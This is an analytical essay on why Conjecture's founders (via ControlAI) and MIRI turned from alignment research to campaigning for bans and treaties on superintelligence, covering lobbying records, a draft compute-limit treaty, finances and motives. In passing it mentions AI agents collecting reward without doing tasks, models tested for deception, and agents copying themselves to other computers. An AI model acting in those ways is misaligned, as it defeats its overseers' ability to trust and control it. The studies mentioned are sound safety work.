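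The evaluation's most useful data are about ministers, who recorded at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which led on AI policy, ministers recorded 314 such meetings and none with ControlAI, and industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. lgonza and the co-author point out that this is not a like-for-like comparison, because ControlAI had concentrated on backbenchers. But British governments control most of the time in the Commons, so persuading backbenchers changes the law only if they can make ministers act. In the campaign's first two years, ministers gave them a hearing but refused both the shutdown power and the ban.

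### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has applied the same method abroad with even fewer people. In Canada, one member of staff met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed, according to lgonza. ControlAI then began a Canadian campaign for a prohibition. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress in person, about 3 per cent of the 535 voting members, and staff in more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period. The group was also working in Germany.

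American politicians have since proposed stricter laws than British ministers would consider. Sanders and Casar, both part of ControlAI's target audience, introduced their bill as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. ControlAI may have advised on it. The bill would temporarily pause systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. That threshold is ten times the upper limit in Miotti's 2023 draft treaty. Companies that broke the law could face what the bill calls a "corporate death penalty", and the government would use export controls and agreements with allies to prevent superintelligence abroad, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

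Some of the bill's support came from inside the industry. The Los Angeles Times quoted a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who was speaking for himself and thought the current path would most likely end in catastrophe. Such people can tell legislators first-hand what the companies are doing, which ControlAI's advisers can't. Their employers have also asked for rules, but not for this ban. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* contrasts the permanent ban with OpenAI's idea of gradually raising limits on AI's intelligence as safety techniques improve.

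Both bills were in committee when Democrats won control of both chambers in the November midterm elections. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, then called for a pause, regulation and a permanent ban. Bills expire at the end of each Congress, and Sanders plans to reintroduce his in January. The new majorities make a hearing more likely, but Trump has resisted much milder oversight and can veto the bill. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, and therefore many Republican votes.

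## MIRI's parallel turn from research to advocacy

MIRI has briefed members of Congress too, and its leaders also came to politics from alignment research. Their research was more mathematical than Conjecture's, and in 2020, before Conjecture existed, they announced that the most ambitious part of it had failed.

### The research before 2020

Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. He wanted smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. After studying the problem he decided he was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. Malo Bourgon, now MIRI's chief executive, gave this account in its January 2024 strategy update. From about 2006 to 2012 the institute mainly tried to build communities of people who took the risks of AI seriously. LessWrong, where Conjecture's founders later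 published much of their work, dates from those years. In 2013 MIRI began to concentrate on Agent Foundations, its name for mathematical research on how a reasoning system should behave when it is part of the world it reasons about.

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024), a member of the Agent Foundations team, wrote that his main question was when one intelligence can trust another. Suppose a program may act only if it can prove, in some formal system of mathematics, that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to replace itself with a faster program that follows the same rule. It can't check everything the faster program will do, so it needs the general principle that whatever the system proves is true. But a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that no consistent system of this kind can prove that principle about itself. The program could approve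 a successor that relied on a weaker system, but that successor could only approve one that relied on a still weaker system. Such results apply to many possible designs of AI, which made them attractive when nobody knew what kind would come first, but they gave little practical help to anyone training a language model.

In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to a more practical programme. Its researchers looked for a way to build powerful AI without gradient descent, the standard training method, and hoped that people could understand the resulting system's thinking. Conjecture had a similar hope for cognitive emulation six years later. MIRI kept this work secret by default, as Conjecture later did with its own research.

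In December 2020, Soares, who was running the institute, wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed" because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. Outsiders can't judge either, since MIRI had published so little. Soares also thought the work was going too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the programme, and others looked for new ideas.

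His verdict did not cover Agent Foundations, which MIRI was still proud of. That work included a theory of how a system should reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses it can consider. MIRI also still had funding. Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation, had given it $4.38 million that year, and MIRI thought its support was strong enough to skip the usual winter fundraiser. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave several million dollars more.

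### Losing hope in research and finding some in politics

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan and explaining its pessimism to other researchers. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote, "I don't actually see a way out through hard work alone". On 1 April 2022 he announced on LessWrong that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity". He did expect alignment to fail, despite the April Fools' Day date, and he advised people to keep doing whatever improved the odds of survival, even slightly. In June he posted *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gave many reasons to expect failure. One was that researchers would be unable to learn from their first serious mistake with a superintelligence, because that mistake would kill everyone.

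Another item on the list was that humanity could not just decide not to build AGI, because chips were everywhere and algorithms kept improving. Yudkowsky had therefore given up on research but did not expect a ban to work either. Bourgon confirmed in 2024 that until recently MIRI had thought a technical solution was much more likely than an effective international agreement, even though the researchers were making little progress.

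That changed in 2023. GPT-4 impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected and made them more pessimistic about the time left. The public and policymakers also took the argument about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. In March, the month Leahy signed the letter asking for a six-month pause, Yudkowsky published "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down" in Time. He proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. The article was the most viewed page on Time's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House briefing, according to Stewart (2024), in *April 2024 Newsletter*. In December, Bourgon was one of 16 guests at a Senate forum on catastrophic risks from AI, where Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, began by asking the guests how likely they thought a disaster was.

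Page views and a senator's interest are weak evidence that governments would stop a profitable industry. Bourgon himself wrote that policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of was even less likely to do so.

### The 2024 strategy and the researchers who left

Bourgon's update put an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI first among MIRI's aims, public communication in support of it second, and research third. If governments were not ready to halt, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop AI development later. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years, or about 2032, close to what Conjecture's staff had forecast that spring.

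MIRI wanted the halt to end eventually, and thought it would be a tragedy if nobody ever built superintelligence. But Soares and Yudkowsky no longer believed that people at today's level of intelligence should attempt alignment. They wanted researchers to make people more intelligent first, for example by simulating brains on computers, and then leave alignment to these smarter people. Leahy and Alfour had rejected brain simulation when they proposed cognitive emulation.

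Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, recorded her disagreement in a footnote to the update. She thought MIRI was best at research, and that technical evidence aimed at government scientists and the heads of laboratories would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She also did not expect much regulation in the following one to three years.

A reader objected that the field had hardly been tested, estimating that only ten to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists had likewise spent decades looking for the ether, the medium in which they thought light travelled, before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. This is a good reason to doubt that alignment is impossible. But MIRI's case rested on the deadline, and the objection gives little reason to expect a solution by 2032, because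 nobody can predict when such a breakthrough will come.

Another reader worried that MIRI would lose all credibility if the labs appeared to make progress on alignment. Someone answering for MIRI said that people should trust it less if it turned out to be wrong. They also admitted that they would be much less keen on government intervention if they thought someone might solve alignment in time. MIRI's support for intervention therefore depends on a technical forecast that further research could in principle overturn.

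At the end of June 2024, MIRI parted ways with the whole Agent Foundations team. The leadership had considered changing the team's focus, or letting it continue as an independent group whose money MIRI would administer, but decided against both. Soares and Yudkowsky had lost faith that such work could produce significant results in time. Demski, who lost his job, wrote that the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He planned to continue the same research and opened a Patreon page to raise money.

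Demski had also tired of secrecy. He found it hard to see how hidden work could do any good. MIRI had always assumed that something would happen if its researchers made a big enough discovery, but he was never clear on what. He also thought the lack of outside feedback had slowed the researchers considerably, though some at MIRI disagreed. Conjecture's experience with its sparse autoencoder report supports his view.

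A reader of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter asked why an organisation campaigning for more time to solve alignment would not fund alignment research. The reader argued that even if smarter people eventually solved the problem, they would benefit from earlier work. MIRI in effect answered that the halt had to come first, because money spent on theory does nothing to secure it and without it the theory will come too late. This would be more convincing if MIRI had been short of money. MIRI (2024) told its supporters that it had $16 million in reserve at the end of 2024, enough for just over two years.

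When the strategy update appeared, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum wondered whether MIRI's staff, recruited for technical ability, could learn to do policy and outreach. MIRI mostly hired new people for that work. By the end of 2025 it had about seven full-time communications staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and a separate technical governance team. It still supported a small amount of alignment research.

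### Plain speaking and the book

Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, said in May 2024 that MIRI wanted to persuade the major powers to "shut down" the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic. She refused because she thought ordinary political bargaining would weaken a strong law until it was useless, and that politicians would pass a strong enough law only if they understood that everyone would otherwise die. She believed plenty of organisations already made milder requests, although many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. She ruled out organising protests, which she thought others did better.

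The main result of this strategy was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. They argue that if anybody builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. MIRI also published a much longer online supplement for readers who wanted the details.

The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, according to MIRI (2025), and Yudkowsky and Soares's interviews drew millions of views. Its unusually varied endorsers included Bengio, the former central banker Ben Bernanke, the actor Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Few of the endorsers were experts in AI, so their praise is better evidence of how widely the worry had spread than of the argument's strength. Some reviewers called the book essential reading and others dismissed it.

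MIRI reported that members of Congress had described the book as a valuable influence on their thinking. It made this claim in an appeal for donations, without naming the members, and conceded that it was too early to assess the book's effect with confidence. Producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned.

### A draft agreement to stop AI development

The technical governance team worked on what governments should do if they were persuaded. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and listed about 400 research questions. Barnett and Scher rated the risk of losing control of AI as high if companies continued much as they do now or if the United States raced ahead with a national project, medium if countries held one another back by threatening sabotage, and low under an international halt. These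 ratings are their own judgements, and the halt did not rate best on everything. It would be difficult to achieve, would delay the benefits of AI, and carried a medium risk of fixing bad values or an oppressive government in place. They called it "not a complete strategy", and so conceded part of the reader's objection when the Agent Foundations team left.

Members of both houses of Congress then asked MIRI which laws would help. Its governance team responded by publishing *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the book's website, while admitting that they were not policy experts. In November they expanded it into a full agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposed that the United States and China start together and bring in other countries later. The team estimated that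 if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

The agreement would limit training in three ways:

- Training a model with more than 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Further training of an existing model would be illegal above 10²³ operations.
- All training above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal.

The top limit is the same as in Miotti's 2023 draft treaty, but that draft would also have banned the use of any model above it. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose training took about four times the limit. This removes one of the strongest practical objections to Miotti's draft.

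To enforce the limits, governments would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored buildings. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each sustains 400 trillion operations a second, they perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second together, and the times to reach the two main limits are:

10²² ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days

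10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 156 million seconds, or about five years

Someone with one permitted cluster could therefore exceed the monitoring limit unnoticed, but would need years to train a prohibited model. A hundred such clusters working together over the internet could do it in 18 days if the connection didn't slow them down. This is one reason the agreement would also restrict research on training models across many locations. Other restrictions would cover more efficient AI chips and methods that greatly improve general-purpose AI or make it much cheaper to train.

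The research rules are harder to enforce than the limits on chips because an algorithm can be written in a notebook. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and other methods to detect forbidden work, which would mean monitoring scientists closely. They acknowledged that the agreement created some openings for authoritarian abuse, though in their view fewer than the present course does. They also expected the agreement to cost the industry money, give up the American lead in AI and risk exposing secrets to inspectors.

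If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, other members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out limited cyber or military attacks on the facilities. Miotti's draft had contained no penalties. The agreement would be hardest to enforce against one of its two founders. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a governing council that at first includes only the United States and China and decides unanimously, so either country could presumably block a finding against itself. Each could still use its own spies to check on the other, and both would have inspectors at every monitored training run. But a serious dispute between them would probably end the agreement, which allows a member to leave with 12 months' notice.

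Scher and colleagues believed their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but admitted that the political will did not exist. The 2026 summary therefore proposed smaller steps. The two countries would first promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure and start tracking chips at home. They would then open secure channels between officials and warn each other of major training runs, before negotiating limits that both could verify.

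### Money and publications in 2026

MIRI's first fundraiser in six years, in December 2025, raised about $3.4 million against a target of $6 million. About 350 donors, more than half of them new, gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched most of it. Early in 2026, MIRI also received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder behind Open Philanthropy. MIRI reported in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) that the fundraiser and these gifts had roughly tripled its reserves.

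In December 2024 MIRI did not know whether its research donors would also fund its campaign. Moskovitz's gift settled much of that question, but MIRI depended on him for about three-fifths of the new money. MIRI planned to spend more of 2026 helping other people raise the alarm and less producing new material. In July the agreement by Scher and colleagues appeared in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI.

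### The two paths compared

| | MIRI | Conjecture and ControlAI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | American 501(c)(3) charity | Conjecture: for-profit company. ControlAI: British company without shareholders and American 501(c)(4) |
| Funders | Foundations and individual donors | Conjecture: venture investors. ControlAI: founding donor unclear |
| Type of research | Mathematics of reasoning systems, then a secret search for an alternative to gradient descent | Experiments on language models, then cognitive emulation |
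| Stated reason for giving up on research | Its own main programme had largely failed, and the whole field was too slow | The Compendium argued in 2024 that alignment research was too slow |
| Date of the turn | Mid-2023, announced in January 2024 | ControlAI began in October 2023, and Conjecture announced its closure in March 2026 |
| Demand | International halt to advanced AI development, with an off switch in the meantime | National bans on superintelligence and controls on its precursors, followed by a treaty |
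| Audience | Policymakers and their advisers, especially in national security, and the public | Mainly legislators, and also ministers, journalists and voters |
| Method | Book, interviews, technical reports and briefings | Individual briefings, signed statements, draft bills and emails from constituents |

MIRI could change course because its donors had funded a mission, not a product. Its leaders still risked losing some donors, and the Agent Foundations researchers lost their jobs. Conjecture had investors and software to sell, so turning the company into a campaign would have been much harder. Leahy could support ControlAI from outside while Conjecture continued its research, so Conjecture did not have to choose publicly between research and campaigning until 2026. MIRI, by contrast, had to explain to its staff and donors why advocacy was replacing research. Its explanation is unusually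 useful because Soares admitted failure three years before the institute had a political strategy to promote.

Some people and ideas connect the two groups. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, then a MIRI researcher, mentored Adam Shimi, who later worked for Conjecture and then ControlAI. Leahy and Alfour listed MIRI among the organisations with ideas similar to cognitive emulation. Bourgon wrote in 2024 that MIRI worked closely with groups whose legal form left them freer to campaign, though he named none. Both groups have also approached Canadian legislators, and Bourgon testified to a House of Commons committee in November 2025. MIRI did not credit ControlAI with the invitation, and the two efforts may have been unconnected.

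American law explains part of the difference in method, because a 501(c)(3) charity such as MIRI may do only limited lobbying, while ControlAI's American arm is freer to lobby. The rest was a choice, as ControlAI begins with a modest request, while Duleba wanted politicians to hear MIRI's whole message at once. ControlAI's method produces signatures, which outsiders can count. MIRI's sales and views are weaker evidence of whether any politician will act, and at the end of 2025 MIRI was still planning to hire someone to measure which arguments worked. But a legislator who has accepted MIRI's argument has already accepted the case for a halt, which ControlAI's first statement doesn't ask for.

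MIRI's agreement would also disrupt the industry far more than ControlAI's British bill, which sets no limit on compute. It would require a company to stop training a model at 10²⁴ operations, whatever the model could do. This rule does not depend on tests that might miss a dangerous ability, but it would also forbid a great deal of harmless training. ControlAI hopes that a middle-sized country can legislate first and then persuade the others. MIRI estimates that even the United States would gain only months by stopping alone.

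## What explains the move from research to campaigning

The move happened in two stages. In autumn 2023, people from Conjecture began campaigning while the company continued its research. In March 2026, Leahy announced the end of the company and joined the campaign full time. If any of the five most likely explanations is correct, the record should contain evidence of it.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
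|---|---|
| The leaders came to expect disaster | Their estimates of the danger rise shortly before they begin to campaign |
| They concluded that research would not succeed in time | They lose confidence in their own research before they begin to campaign |
| Politics became more open after ChatGPT | Groups with quite different research and finances turn to politics at about the same time |
| Conjecture ran short of money or could not compete | Campaigning grows as the company's cash falls |
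| People who have no frontier model (one of the most capable of the day), and no shares in a company that has one, lose less from a halt | Outsiders ask for a ban, and insiders ask for something milder |

### Pessimism and faith in research

In December 2022, while Conjecture was still devoted to research, Leahy told Rohin Shah that he was deeply pessimistic. The staff survey of April 2023 found the same mood, but it can't show a change because there was no earlier survey. Conjecture said on its website that it had "always believed" that control is the core problem of advanced AI. Companies often overstate how consistent they have been, but the launch announcement of April 2022 supports the claim.

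There is also reason to doubt that rising pessimism alone would send anyone into politics. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if nothing changes, r the chance that a year of research would prevent a catastrophe that was otherwise coming, and c the chance that a year of campaigning would. The benefit of research is then p × r and the benefit of campaigning is p × c. If p rises from 0.6 to 0.8, both benefits grow by a third and the better choice stays the same. Suppose a founder in 2022 puts r at 0.1 per cent and c at 0.01 per cent, so research looks ten times as useful. If c rises to 0.2 per cent the next year, campaigning looks twice as useful, even though p has not changed. In practice, people who grow more pessimistic have often lowered their estimate of r too, but in that case their loss of faith in research explains the switch.

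Leahy did lose faith in some research. In March 2023, seven months before ControlAI began, he gave a talk at MIT arguing that interpretability faced serious barriers to making superintelligence safe and would probably do net harm. But he was criticizing only one kind of research, and he had just proposed another.

In February 2024, four months after ControlAI's first campaign, Leahy wrote an anniversary post for Conjecture that suggests he had not given up on technical work. He wrote that after "many months of dead ends" the company was now "all in on CoEm" and had never been so certain that it had a path forward. He dated the first versions of the idea to late summer 2022 and said that it had taken another year of work after early 2023 to be sure of it. In his description, language models trained partly on synthetic data would work with ordinary software to do each small step with perfect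 accuracy. He claimed that a CoEm that could do a task once could do it any number of times without a fault.

The post was partly an advertisement. Leahy said in it that the company had its first enterprise customers and was looking for a few more, so he had a commercial reason to sound optimistic about the product. He also promised only control, by which he meant knowing what a system can and can't do and having it do exactly what people tell it to do. He called this a subproblem of the "monumentally harder" problem of alignment, which nobody had solved. He could therefore believe in his product and still believe that no one would align a superintelligence in time. By the autumn, when he and his co-authors published the Compendium, the belief about superintelligence had become the prominent one.

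A general loss of faith in research therefore fits MIRI, whose leaders admitted failure in 2020 and turned to politics in 2023, much better than it fits Conjecture, whose leaders turned to politics before admitting failure. Loss of faith may explain why Leahy was willing to stop in 2026. Conjecture's technical results from 2025 would help settle whether it does, if they were published.

### The opening after ChatGPT

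OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within six months Leahy had been on CNN, Yudkowsky had been in Time, and the heads of the leading companies had signed a warning about extinction. MIRI's leaders have said that the public's response in 2023 changed their minds about politics. The best evidence for this explanation is that MIRI turned to campaigning in the same year as Conjecture, even though MIRI had no product or venture investors and its research had little in common with Conjecture's.

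The new public interest in AI after ChatGPT came out is the obvious candidate for what widened the Conjecture founders' idea of what was possible, though the timing doesn't fit perfectly. They were already more hopeful about coordination before the release, but they were not yet thinking of laws. By October 2023 Miotti was drafting a treaty.

Others in the field were moving the same way. In February 2026, a month before Leahy's announcement, the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed the guests at its Summit on Existential Security, a small event. The organisers described the guests as leaders and key thinkers on AI safety and other threats to humanity's survival. Fifty-nine of them agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, and the mean was 34. The answers ranged from 5 to 95 per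 cent, and nine people gave 70 or more. The median guest gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2033. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to automate over 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

The organisers also asked which areas most needed significantly more resources, and each guest could choose up to three. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Only 15 per cent chose technical safety research, which came tenth of 14. The guests favoured advocacy even though they were much less gloomy than Conjecture's staff had been in 2023, when the median answer to a similar question was 80 per cent. That question, however, was about AI alone and had no time limit.

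But the survey doesn't show that safety leaders had given up on research. They were saying where extra money should go, and a guest who valued research more than advocacy could still leave it off the list if they thought research was well funded and advocacy neglected. The sample is also narrow. One critic guessed that the people invited represented about 30 per cent of thinking on the subject, and complained that some had read prominent memos arguing for particular priorities before they answered. An organiser replied that many guests had probably filled in the survey before reading the memos, but did not have the full data. The memos argued for more attention to people who might use AI to seize power, which is a different worry from Leahy's. The guests leaned very slightly towards spending less on the risk of AI systems taking over by themselves.

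Researchers outside that circle gave quite different answers. In an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, half of the median dates for full automation lay between about 2045 and some time after 2120. That survey is older and uses a more demanding definition of automation, but the gap is far too wide to treat the summit's answers as representative of expert opinion.

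### Conjecture's accounts

Conjecture does not seem to have built a large business. In early 2023 its product was Verbalize, a transcription service. In June 2023, critics thought Verbalize was easy to use but no more powerful than free models such as OpenAI's Whisper, and estimated that about a third of Conjecture's staff worked on products. The company then turned to business customers. It did not report its turnover, which British law lets small companies omit.

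The accounts for 2024, which Endole's *Conjecture Ltd* summarises, are the last that the company had filed by the start of 2026:

| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | £7.66 million | £2.86 million |
| Total assets | £8.94 million | £4.34 million |
| Liabilities | £21.14 million | £0.38 million |
| Net assets | −£12.2 million | £3.96 million |
| Employees | 25 | 21 |

The 2023 figures come from reversing the changes Endole lists. The company can't have paid off £20.8 million in cash when it had less than £8 million. More probably, early investors had put in money for a right to shares later, which accountants may record as a liability, and the company gave them the shares in 2024. It filed new resolutions and articles of association that January, as companies often do when they reorganise their shares. If this is right, investors had put in about $26 million, well over twice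 the sum the critics knew of, and the company lost about £4.6 million in 2024. The filings don't prove this explanation, because a creditor forgiving a debt would produce the same totals.

Conjecture's cash fell by £400,000 a month. At that rate, the remaining £2.86 million would have run out in early August 2025. The company lasted until at least March 2026, so it must have raised money, earned more, or roughly halved its spending.

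Lack of money can't explain why the campaign began, because ControlAI started in October 2023 and Conjecture ended that year with enough cash for about 19 months at its 2024 rate of loss. But lack of money is a good explanation for when Leahy left. By the end of 2024, Conjecture had 21 people and little more than half a year's money, and it was still publishing plans for what its product would become. Its accounts for 2025, due by the end of September 2026, should show how much was left when he decided to leave.

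Conjecture was weaker than the big laboratories partly by choice. It had promised not to push the frontier, which is what many AI investors pay for. Beren Millidge, who co-wrote the sparse autoencoder report, has since co-founded the AI company Zyphra. None of Zyphra's founders was famous or came from a large laboratory, yet it grew to about 50 people by promising AI research and forming hardware partnerships with large companies. After 18 months the founders turned down an offer of more than $10 million for the company. So somebody from Conjecture could still raise money to build AI. Conjecture may have had a harder time because its chief executive was also asking governments to restrict AI. If so, the campaign helped to weaken the company.

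### ControlAI's donors

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, is one of ControlAI's backers, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*, which gave no amount. ControlAI lists nine people on its website, most of them in policy or advocacy, so it must need far less money than it takes to train a large language model.

Tallinn's other giving is easier to trace. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists him as one of six donors who have each given MIRI at least $500,000 since it began. In 2025, a panel of 12 people advised him on a round of grants worth $34.92 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). Dustin Moskovitz, another of MIRI's large donors, joined him as a funder in the 2026 round.

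This weakens the comparison between MIRI and Conjecture a little. If Tallinn funds both MIRI and ControlAI, they may have turned to politics partly because their donors wanted them to. But there is no evidence that Tallinn asked for this, and MIRI was well funded when its strategy changed. Tallinn also funds work other than campaigning. He gave $600,000 in January 2025 to Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, and his fund gave it $646,000 more in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our funding*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants for a conference on applied category theory, a branch of mathematics, and Fortune (2020) reported that Tallinn had made a gift to a technology company for work on ordinary harms such as biased algorithms. Epoch AI's largest grant, $22.7 million in October 2026, came from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), so someone who mainly wanted philanthropic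 money could have raised a lot of it for research.

Advocacy funding still creates incentives. A campaign group whose donors give because they fear extinction would lose income if it announced that the danger had receded. It also has reason to prefer results it can count, such as signatures, to results that matter more but take longer. Researchers who depend on the same donors face some of this pressure too, but they would still have a field to work in if they found that alignment was easier than expected, while ControlAI would have to close or find another cause. These incentives don't make ControlAI's claims false, but they are a reason to check them against the views of people whose income doesn't depend on the answer.

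Such people are scarce, because the other side has much more money. Leading the Future, a network of American political action committees that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry, has received over $140 million since its launch in August 2025, four times Tallinn's 2025 round. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Tallinn, who funds people seeking a ban on superintelligence, has also invested in the race to build it. He led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Fortune described him as an early backer of OpenAI.

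### Researchers who kept to technical work

Several of Conjecture's best-known researchers left and continued to do alignment research, which suggests that Conjecture's experience had not proved such research hopeless. Lee Sharkey and Millidge helped to found Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Sharkey continued his interpretability work there, and Millidge later started Zyphra. Sid Black, one of Conjecture's three founders, resigned as a director on 20 December 2023 and later worked at the British government's AI Security Institute on tests of whether AI agents can copy themselves to other computers.

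Millidge and Leahy worked on alignment at the same company but came away with opposite views of how hard it is. They now agree on little except how close AGI is, which Millidge believes is only a few breakthroughs away. He thinks that ordinary language models pose little threat and that developers can align them fairly easily. He worries somewhat more about agents trained by reinforcement learning, because they may find ways to collect a reward without doing the task, but he expects developers to work on this because it also makes the agents less useful. He thinks it is much harder to keep a system stable if it goes on learning after release, since nobody can test it thoroughly in advance.

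Millidge owns part of an AI company, and Leahy now works for a group that opposes the most ambitious AI companies. Each man's opinion suits his job. Their jobs may have shaped their beliefs, or their beliefs may have led them to choose different jobs. The second explanation fits the dates better. Leahy was already pessimistic when he was running an AI company, and Millidge traces most of his core ideas to 2022 and 2023, especially to his time at Conjecture.

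By 2024, departures had probably left Conjecture with fewer people who would argue for the old programme. Black stopped being a director two months after ControlAI began, and many of the interpretability researchers had already gone. Alfour, Miotti and Shimi, who stayed close to Leahy, shared his politics.

### Anthropic and the dispute over pacing

Anthropic is the most successful organisation to have drawn the opposite conclusion from similar fears. It holds that safety researchers need to work with the most capable models, because some dangers and remedies appear only at that scale, and that a company has to build such models to have them. The history of sparse autoencoders supports part of this, since larger laboratories with far more computing power than Conjecture found out how far the method could be taken. But this approach means Anthropic has to compete, and each improvement it makes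 puts pressure on its rivals.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right, the news agency ANI reported.

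Miotti answered that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat at hand". Taken literally, this is wrong on his own premises. If superintelligence were four years away at the present speed and learning to control it would take six, halving the companies' speed would give researchers eight years, enough to finish. His own 2024 plan depended on a similar idea, since it was meant to gain 20 years.

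His argument is stronger if control would take much longer than the delay, or if nobody knows how long it would take. If control is 12 years away, halving the speed of development only postpones the disaster from year four to year eight. A pacing agreement would need a rule against taking the last step until somebody has shown it to be safe, and Amodei's three measures, as ANI described them, don't include one. An on-site evaluator can report a danger, but the report doesn't stop the training run. Anthropic's own position raises another difficulty, because if the most useful safety research needs the newest models, slowing the models also slows some of the research. Pacing would then gain less than simple arithmetic suggests.

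Miotti wants the United States and Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then seek agreements with other countries one by one. Credible deterrence would back the agreements, and the West would use its hold over advanced chips to verify them. He insisted that this "does not mean a global regulator". In 2023, by contrast, he proposed a single international laboratory. ControlAI has also given Republican and Democratic congressional offices a draft bill that would allow other AI development, including for defence. Miotti could point to some sympathy on the right too, since the vice-president, JD Vance, had told AI companies to stop if they were building Frankenstein.

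The chief executives asked to go slower, while the campaigner, who has no model to lose, asked for a ban, as one would expect if people's jobs influence what they ask for. Employees of the companies fit this pattern less neatly. Around 1,300 signed a statement asking the American government to help them pace AI progress. Jacob Coxon gave up money by resigning from Anthropic before his shares had vested, NDTV reported. Evan Hubinger gave a high estimate of the danger while working at Anthropic, and a member of OpenAI's safety team publicly backed the Sanders and Casar bill. Owning shares doesn't stop employees from speaking out, though it may well affect how many do.

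### Sincerity and self-interest

The dates, filed accounts and public statements are evidence, but nearly everything about why people acted is inference, including the idea that money determined when Leahy left. The best-supported inferences are that Conjecture's leaders feared superintelligence throughout, that the politics of 2023 made a campaign look worthwhile, and that the company's finances mattered more at the end than at the beginning.

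The best evidence for the campaigners' sincerity is that they asked for restrictions while they were running an AI company. Conjecture was building its own language models, and the lower limit in Miotti's 2023 draft treaty would have imposed safeguards even on models as small as GPT-J-6B. A lobbyist for small developers would have set the limit much higher. In June 2023, when the company had money, its leadership was already telling its critics to push for a ban. Leahy later left a company that he controlled for a non-profit in which nobody can own shares.

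A cynic would reply that Conjecture stood to gain from the same proposals. Its largest rivals would have had to stop, and Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis had named cognitive emulation among the designs their international laboratory might try. By 2026 the company Leahy was giving up may have been worth very little, and in return he got a senior post in a campaign that was gaining support. Public alarm about AI also makes people who warned about it early more important. Leahy would probably have made the same choice that March whether he was acting from conviction or ambition.

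The strongest evidence of Anthropic's sincerity is that Amodei bound his own company first and that several of its researchers have said frightening things in public under their own names. But a slower race suits a company already near the front, because it keeps selling its existing models while newcomers face the same limits. Miotti complained in City AM that some companies that say AI could destroy humanity were also lobbying against regulation.

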